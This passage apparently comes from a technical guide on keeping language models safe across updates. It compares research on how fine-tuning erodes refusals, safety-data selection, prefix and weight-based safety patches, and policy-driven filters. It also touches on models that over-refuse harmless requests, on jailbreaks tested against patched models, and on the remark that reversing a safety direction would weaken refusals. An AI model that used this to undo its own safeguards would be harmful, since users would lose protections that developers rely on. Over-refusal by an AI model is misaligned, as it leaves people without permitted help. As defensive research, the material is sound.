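|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails, balanced refusals | 27.9% | 22.7% | 71.7% |
| BeaverTails, DataRx | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
| Aegis, random | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, balanced refusals | 6.0% | 5.7% | 32.9% |
| Aegis, DataRx | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |

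Training with randomly chosen BeaverTails examples left all three models less safe than training with no safety data, while the same amount of Aegis data made them safer. In tests on mathematics training, adding more BeaverTails data reduced safety further. Some responses in BeaverTails comply with the harmful request. In one published example, the user asks how to slip an insect into someone's food, and the "safe" response starts explaining how to get a friend to eat one. Llama 3 refused this request before fine-tuning, so training on the example would teach it to behave worse.

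DataRx looks for examples that correct something the model gets wrong. The model first writes its own response to each harmful prompt. The method then scores that response and the dataset's response by how closely their internal vectors resemble those of known refusals rather than known harmful answers. The difference between the scores determines the ranking:

$$\text{value of example} = R(\text{dataset response}) - R(\text{model's own response})$$

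For a question about defacing Mount Rushmore, the dataset's refusal scored 0.14 and the model's own response scored −0.10, so the example's value was 0.24. For a question about robbing the Louvre, the model's own refusal was already at least as clear as the dataset's, and the value was −0.02.

The paper's summary emphasises the drop from 59.2% to 13.7% on Llama 3, but most of that difference comes from damage done by the random BeaverTails examples. The rate was 20.2% with no safety data and 13.7% with the selected data, though another table in the paper gives 17.2% for the selected data. For Llama and Mistral, random examples from Aegis protected better than the best selection from BeaverTails.

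Developers can also rewrite poor responses. Pham and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write refusals to about 3,000 harmful prompts from BeaverTails, for roughly $0.70. The new pairs protected the model better than the original pairs labelled safe. A developer should read a sample of any public safety dataset before mixing it in, and replace the responses if they don't fit the policy.

The learning rate also affects how much safety the model loses. Zhang and colleagues found that all three models lost more safety on most tasks when the rate was ten times as high, but task accuracy usually improved. A developer who looks only at accuracy is therefore likely to choose settings that weaken safety.

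### Safety data that resembles the later task

The original safety data can also affect how well a model's safety withstands later training. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 2 base models on ordinary conversations plus 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples. They chose safety examples that were most similar to the later task's data, least similar to it, or random, measuring similarity by a model's internal vectors for each example. They then trained the models on Alpaca or on SAMSum, a collection of chat messages to summarise. These are the failure rates for the models trained on 5,000 safety examples.

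| Model | Later task | Most similar | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Alpaca | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| 7B | SAMSum | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| 13B | Alpaca | 52.8% | 53.3% | 48.7% |
| 13B | SAMSum | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% |

The least similar data also gave the lowest rate in all four comparisons with 1,000 examples. The differences are mostly small, but such a consistent result is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the most similar data did not always give the highest rate. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that safety training on a narrow range of prompts close to the later task makes the model more likely to overfit when it is trained on that task.

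The amount of safety data had a larger effect. With all 7,774 safety examples, the 7B model's rate was 32.3% after Alpaca and 29.7% after SAMSum, lower than with any selected subset. Mixing safety examples into the later training helped more. When they made up 3% of the SAMSum data, the 7B model's rate fell from 39.0% to 4.3% with the most similar original safety data and from 35.7% to 2.0% with the least similar. A deployer that cannot choose the original safety data can therefore still protect the model substantially by adding safety examples to later training.

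Safety examples mixed into later training may work better when they resemble the new task. Zhang and colleagues also rewrote safety examples in the new task's format and style, which lowered Llama 3's failure rate from 59.2% to 20.5% with BeaverTails and from 7.5% to 6.1% with Aegis. This is compatible with the results of Hsiung and colleagues, because the rewritten examples were part of the new training and could teach the model to refuse in the new format as well.

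### How much a safety score can vary

Small differences between these methods are hard to interpret because the same training recipe can produce models with quite different scores. Fraser and colleagues repeated each training run with five random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples, and tested the models on 440 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench. The failure rate varied most for Llama 3.2 1B after four passes through Dolly, ranging from 73% to 82% depending on the seed.

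If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a range of 9 points over five runs implies a standard deviation of about 3.9 points. Two runs of the same recipe could then differ by almost 11 points by chance ($1.96 \times \sqrt{2} \times 3.9$). Averaging five runs of each recipe would reduce that to about 5 points. Many comparisons in this field use one run per method.

Scores can also vary between tests of the same model. Most products choose each token partly at random, and the temperature setting controls how random the choice is. When Fraser and colleagues tested the same model five times at a temperature of 0.7, the results varied more after fine-tuning than before. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the average failure rate of the Llama models but had no clear effect on the Mistral models.

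The researchers also used a separate tool to score how toxic the responses to hate speech requests were. After training on Dolly, Mistral's responses became more toxic on average, and some were extremely toxic. The Llama model complied more often, but the average toxicity of its responses changed much less, and in one case it fulfilled the request with an essentially harmless answer.

Training on a narrow task can also make safety harder to measure, because the model may stop writing normal responses, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues' Qwen model did. Zhang and colleagues used the same judge, Llama Guard 3, and three of their seven tasks had fixed answer options, so some of the failures they counted may have been meaningless replies. Such replies can also make a model look safer. Alssum and colleagues' film review model had a failure rate of only 6.2% after ordinary SFT, but a model that has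 learned to reply "positive" or "negative" might reply the same way to a harmful request, which would count as safe without showing that the model can still refuse.

### What to test after each update

The pharmacy therefore has to repeat its safety tests after every training run, even one that only adds stock information. It should test the exact version it plans to release, because another run with the same data and settings can produce a less safe model. If the update has several stages, the pharmacy should test after each one to find which stage caused any damage.

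The old and new versions need the same prompts, judge, system prompt and temperature, with the temperature set as in the product. At a temperature above zero, each prompt needs several responses. The tests should cover at least four things:

- harmful requests in general, including some in the format of the new task
- every fault repaired earlier, since a general test may contain nothing about prescriptions
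- harmless requests that look dangerous, especially if the developer mixed in or replayed safety examples
- ordinary open-ended requests, to check that the model still writes meaningful answers and that its safety score can be trusted

Detecting a change in how often a rare fault occurs takes many test attempts. Suppose the repaired chatbot reveals a prescription in 1% of attempts and an update raises this to 3%. The pharmacy needs about 770 independent attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level. With 100 attempts each, it would expect one failure before the update and three after, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

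A judge model can grade most of these responses, but people should read some from each version, especially after training on short answers, so the pharmacy has to pay for labelling again with every update.

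## Safety patches between model releases

Software companies usually correct a single fault with a small patch and save larger changes for the next release. In *Patching LLMs Like Software*, Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute and IBM, propose doing the same for language models. They have in mind a company that releases a major model once or twice a year, whose customers keep running the old one with known faults until the next release. Their patch is a trained prefix. When they trained it on two more repairs, it lost most of the first.

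### Fifty vectors before every prompt

A language model converts each input token into a vector before processing it. The patch adds 50 vectors before those of every prompt. These vectors don't have to match any word, so training can give them whatever values work best. The model's weights stay fixed. In Llama 2 7B, each vector has 4,096 numbers, so the patch has 204,800, about 0.003% of the model's parameter count.

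The vectors start as copies of those for a short instruction, such as "Generate safe responses". Training then has two stages:

1. In the SFT stage, a safer reference model answers the training prompts. Training adjusts the patch so that the original model reproduces those answers.
2. In the DPO stage, the reference model supplies the preferred response to each prompt and the original model supplies the rejected one.

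After SFT alone, the patched model wrote fluently but was almost as toxic as before. It ranked the preferred response above the rejected one only about half the time. DPO alone reduced toxicity but made the text much less fluent.

Two filters removed uninformative preference pairs. For toxicity, an automatic service scored each response from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more toxic. The filter kept a pair only if the two scores differed by more than 0.3 and the preferred response scored no more than 0.5. A pair with scores of 0.95 and 0.6, for example, failed because the preferred response was still toxic. For harmful requests, the filter kept a pair only if Llama Guard 3 judged the preferred response safe and the rejected one unsafe.

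### Results for toxicity

The main test used sentence openings that often lead to toxic text. Each model wrote 25 continuations per opening, and the toxic rate is the share of openings with at least one toxic continuation. Perplexity measures how badly another language model predicts the text, so a higher value usually means less fluent writing. The MMLU scores, which measure general knowledge, come from a separate run.

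| Model | Unpatched | Safety instruction | Patched | Reference model | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 99.2% | 83.1% | 12.5% | 46.7% | 8.7 → 10.9 | 45.7% → 45.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98.3% | 89.1% | 45.8% | 35.8% | 8.0 → 14.4 | 66.0% → 65.9% |
| Aya 23 8B | 96.7% | 90.3% | 12.5% | 16.7% | 9.1 → 12.6 | 49.4% → 44.0% |

Two of the patched models were less toxic than the reference models they learned from, possibly because the preferred response in each pair was the least toxic of 25 that the reference model generated. The patches also reduced toxicity on a second set of prompts, where Llama 2's toxic rate fell from 84.2% to 5.8%.

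However, the size of the gain is uncertain. The paper gives toxic rates of 12.5%, 18.3% and 43% for the patched Llama 2 in different experiments. The 18.3% rate is higher than the 12.5% rate even though it comes from only five continuations per opening, which should turn up fewer toxic ones than 25.

Fluency and knowledge also declined in some models. The patched Llama 3 had a perplexity of 14.4, compared with 9.5 for its reference model, although the paper describes the two as similar. Aya lost about five points on MMLU overall, with drops of 11 points on world religions and 14 on computer security.

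The safety instruction was only three words long, and the Llama models were base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions. The test is therefore weak evidence of how a patch compares with a careful system prompt for a chat model.

### Gender bias and harmful requests

The researchers measured gender bias as the share of generated sentences that contained any gendered word. The patch reduced this share from 29% to 1% in Llama 2 7B and from 33% to 0% in Vicuna 13B, a chat model built on Llama. The safety instruction changed it by only one percentage point. This measure counts every "he" or "she" as bias, even when the word is accurate.

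A second measure compares the probabilities of female and male words as the next token. A score of zero means they are equally likely. Vicuna 13B's score fell only from 0.45 to 0.43 after the patch, while its reference model scored 0.14. The patched model had stopped writing gendered words but still gave one gender's words a higher probability.

Another problem is that a patched model can ignore its prompt. In published examples from the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna, the patched model continued two different openings, one about a friend who likes grey and one about a friend who likes collecting, with the same sentences about someone sociable who enjoys learning new things. Such text does well on both the bias count and perplexity because it contains no gendered words and is easy to predict.

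To test the patch on harmful requests, the researchers first made three models more compliant by fine-tuning them on ordinary instructions. These models gave unsafe answers to 68–70% of 320 requests. A safety instruction reduced this to 28–57%, and the patch reduced it to zero, the same as the reference models. Three types of jailbreak that had always worked on the unpatched models failed in every test of the patched ones.

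A model that refuses everything would get the same result, and Arif and colleagues report no false refusal rate. This is a real concern because the patched model and the reference model have the same perplexity to four decimal places in all three cases. Either the two wrote practically identical text, perhaps the same stock refusal each time, or someone copied a column by mistake. As in the Egida experiments, Llama Guard 3 both selected the training pairs and graded the results.

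### Whether a patch is cheaper than LoRA

The researchers also trained a LoRA adapter for Llama 2 7B on the same toxicity data, in the same two stages. The toxicity score is the score of the most toxic response to each prompt, averaged over all prompts.

| Method | Trained parameters | Training time | Extra time per request | Toxicity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 16 | 40 million | 2.32 hours | 24% | 0.21 |
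| LoRA, rank 1 | 2.5 million | 2.00 hours | 22.5% | 0.24 |
| Patch | 0.2 million | 1.70 hours | 2.5% | 0.24 |

The patch has about 200 times fewer parameters than the larger LoRA and is nearly as effective. It may not be faster, though, because a developer can add LoRA's matrices to the original weights before serving the model, which removes the extra computation. The patch adds 50 tokens of input to every request, although a server can process them once and reuse the result. Twenty examples of good behaviour might add 10,000 tokens.

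The paper also compares the 1.7 GPU-hours for the patch with about 96 for training the reference model. But the patch requires a reference model, so a developer who has to train one needs about 98 GPU-hours in total. Most of the difference between the patch and the reference model comes from the amount of data, since the patch used 1,079 examples and the reference model 24,576. LoRA took only 36% longer than the patch on the same data.

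File size matters more for customers who run the model on their own devices. The patch is 4.71 megabytes, while the full model is 13 gigabytes and takes 19 minutes to download on a typical connection. A rank-16 LoRA would be about 80 megabytes at two bytes per number, which is also small enough to send quickly.

### Where the comparison with software breaks down

Unlike a software fix, this kind of patch needs a model that already behaves well on the prompts in question. This reference model can come from another family, which makes the requirement easier to meet. When Llama 3's reference model supplied the training responses for Llama 2, the patched Llama 2 had a toxic rate of 5.0%, compared with 18.3% for its own family's reference. But if every available model makes the same mistake, someone has to write the good responses. A company may have good reasons not to release the reference model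 itself, such as a licence or the cost of serving it.

Only someone who runs the model can install the patch, because an ordinary text interface doesn't let customers send vectors. Training the patch also requires access to the target model's weights, although the reference model only has to supply text.

The most important difference from a software patch is that a safety patch's small size doesn't reduce the number of tests it needs. A software patch usually changes a few known lines of code, and programmers can trace which functions use them. The 50 vectors precede every request, harmful or not, and nothing in the training confines their effect to the fault. Aya's patch, for example, targeted toxic language but also made the model worse at questions about computer security.

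Unlike software updates, patches can also lose much of their effect when combined. The paper's conclusion says that developers can combine patches by placing them one after another, but most of the toxic output returned when the researchers tried this with three patches. The bias patch by itself seemed to eliminate toxic text, but the researchers attribute this to badly degraded, repetitive writing.

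### Patches that edit the weights

An earlier method, SafePatching, changes the weights and doesn't need a safer model. Zhao, Hu and colleagues introduced it in *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024). They started with a chat model $\theta$ and a set of harmful requests with harmful answers. They trained one copy of the model to make those answers less likely and another to make them more likely. The second copy loses its safety training, so it also stops refusing harmless requests. Subtracting the original weights from each copy's weights gives a safety patch $P_S$ from the first copy and a patch against false refusals $P_F$ from the second.

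Simply adding both patches would cause conflicts, because they push the model in opposite directions. The method therefore gives priority to weights that matter for safety but not for false refusals, fills up each patch with a random selection of its other changes, and discards the rest. The final model is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \frac{\alpha \tilde P_S + \beta \tilde P_F}{p}$$

where $\tilde P_S$ and $\tilde P_F$ are the reduced patches, $p$ is the share of changes kept, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of each patch. If the method keeps a quarter of the changes, it multiplies them by four to compensate for the missing ones.

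| Llama 2 7B chat | Jailbreaks that succeed, unseen requests | False refusals, XSTest | Conversation score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.0% | 8.0% | 6.01 |
| Safety patch only | 7.0% | 10.7% | 5.88 |
| False-refusal patch only | 86.0% | 0% | 5.76 |
| Simple addition of both | 7.5% | 7.3% | 6.08 |
| SafePatching | 7.5% | 3.3% | 6.14 |

SafePatching reduced both harmful answers and false refusals, which few methods in this field achieve. Simple addition with the same random reduction was equally safe, so the careful selection of weights mainly lowered false refusals. That difference was about ten of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, and one person labelled the refusals. In a test of three successive patches for different topics, harmful answers averaged 8.4%, compared with 24.8% originally, but an average over the three stages can hide a decline in the earliest repair. Zhao and colleagues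 tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters.

A newer method addresses the loss of safety through further training. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, consider an organisation that downloads a fine-tuned model without knowing how its maker trained it. They take the well-behaved chat model from the same family and compare its internal vectors for harmful and harmless prompts. The difference between the two averages gives a direction $v$ of length 1. They then change selected weight matrices $W$ by

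$$\Delta W = \lambda\, v\,(v^\top W)$$

This strengthens the part of the matrix's output along $v$. If the output is (3, 4), the direction is (1, 0) and $\lambda$ is 0.2, the new output is (3.6, 4). The method needs no training, and finding the direction takes one or two minutes on an older GPU for a model of 1 to 2 billion parameters. The same patch then fits every fine-tuned model from that family.

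The researchers tested it on 20 public models from four families. All scores in the table run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| Family | Harmful requests handled safely | Cyber misuse handled safely | Harmless requests accepted | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50.9 → 59.3 | 56.1 → 59.1 | 30.0 → 27.9 | 7.3 → 7.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 64.7 → 68.2 | 60.1 → 69.0 | 26.3 → 24.4 | 22.0 → 22.6 |
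| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0 → 67.2 | 66.6 → 70.5 | 31.3 → 26.9 | 23.1 → 24.7 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.7 → 58.3 | 66.6 → 69.6 | 41.1 → 33.5 | 43.0 → 40.5 |

Average safety improved in every family, but the models also accepted fewer harmless requests. In the largest models, general ability fell as well, and together the two losses slightly outweighed the safety gains. The averages don't show that three of the Llama 1B models got worse overall, one of them by 2 points. Another lost 1.8 points, but using ordinary instructions as the harmless prompts turned that loss into a gain of 0.5.

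Three judge models graded the responses, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of them. On the small models, using one judge instead of the majority could turn the measured safety gain into a loss. Han and Takahashi therefore rely on the figures only for the direction of the effect. They advise organisations to measure each patched model before a high-risk release and to treat an untested patch as a temporary measure at best. They also warn that reversing the sign of the patch would weaken a model's refusals.

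### When the base model is retired

All of these patches depend on a particular model or model family, and a customer who rents a model has no control over how long it stays available. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of products the company is withdrawing, customers can use their fine-tuned models until OpenAI deprecates the base models. "Deprecated" usually means that a model has been given an end date, but a reply in the company's developer forum, *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, interprets it here as the actual shutdown. That fits another OpenAI rule, that fine-tuned versions follow the same shutdown schedule as their base models. On 1 October 2026, for example, the company gave six months' notice that it would shut down GPT-5.1 on 1 April 2027.

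OpenAI customers will soon be unable to train a replacement for a retired fine-tuned model on its platform. The forum post *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* quotes an email in which the company says it is winding down its fine-tuning platform. Existing active customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027. After that, a customer whose base model shuts down will have to use an unmodified model or move to another provider. Customers could fine-tune replacements on newer models during an earlier retirement, described in OpenAI's *GPT 4 API general availability*.

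How long a fine-tuned model stays available depends on the host as well as the model. When Azure still offered GPT-3.5 Turbo, Microsoft's *Model retirements* listed a different retirement schedule for fine-tuned models than for their base models. A developer who downloads open weights has no shutdown date, but will still want to change models when better ones appear.

| From the old project | Use with a new base model |
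|---|---|
| Prompts that revealed the fault | Reusable |
| Good responses | Reusable if they still fit the policy, though the new model's own wording may work better |
| Rejected responses | The new model has to produce its own |
| General data written by the old model | The new model should answer the prompts again |
| LoRA matrices, patch vectors, safety directions | Not reusable |
| Tests | Reusable, but someone should check that they are still hard enough |

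A trained patch can have the right dimensions for a new model and still be useless on it. Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B both use vectors of 4,096 numbers, but the numbers mean different things in each model. Arif and colleagues call their patches portable between models, but in their experiments they transferred the reference model's responses and trained a new patch for each target model.

The tests are therefore the most valuable thing to keep. A developer should run them on the new model before training it, because the new model may not have the old fault. If it doesn't, repeating the repair would only add cost and the risk of false refusals.

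### A filter with a written policy

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and use a separate one to check requests or responses. Most of these filters are trained on a fixed set of categories. Llama Guard 3's categories, for example, don't include political propaganda. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model released in October 2025, instead takes a written policy along with the text to check, reasons about whether the text breaks the policy, and returns a verdict.

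This makes policy changes much cheaper. If the school decided to allow one-sided speeches for classroom debates, it would edit a paragraph, whereas the fine-tuned political model would need new pairs and a new training run. The filter also keeps working when the school replaces its chatbot's base model. Either way, someone still has to test the result, since a small change in wording can affect cases nobody had in mind.

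The cost moves from training to use. Suppose the policy has 1,000 tokens, the exchange has 500, and the filter writes 200 tokens of reasoning. Each check then involves 1,700 tokens. For a filter with 8 billion parameters, at 2 operations per parameter per token, that is

$$2 \times (8 \times 10^9) \times 1{,}700 = 2.7 \times 10^{13} \text{ operations}$$

The DPO run on 2,000 pairs estimated earlier took $1.28 \times 10^{17}$ operations, as many as about 4,700 checks. Storing the processed policy reduces the computation per check, so the same number of operations covers about 11,400 checks. A small school might not run that many before its policy changes again, while a large product could run them within an hour. Users also have to wait for the verdict if the filter checks each response before they see it.

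A filter can only block a response or make the model generate another. It can keep the pharmacy's chatbot from revealing a prescription to someone who claims to be a nurse, and the pharmacy could write that rule the day it discovers the fault. But it can't teach the chatbot to explain how a real nurse should request the information, and it will block some acceptable responses, adding to the model's own wrong refusals. Blocking responses would also do little to fix a sycophantic model, because its users need a better answer to the same question. For such faults, a filter can at most limit the harm while the developer prepares better training data.
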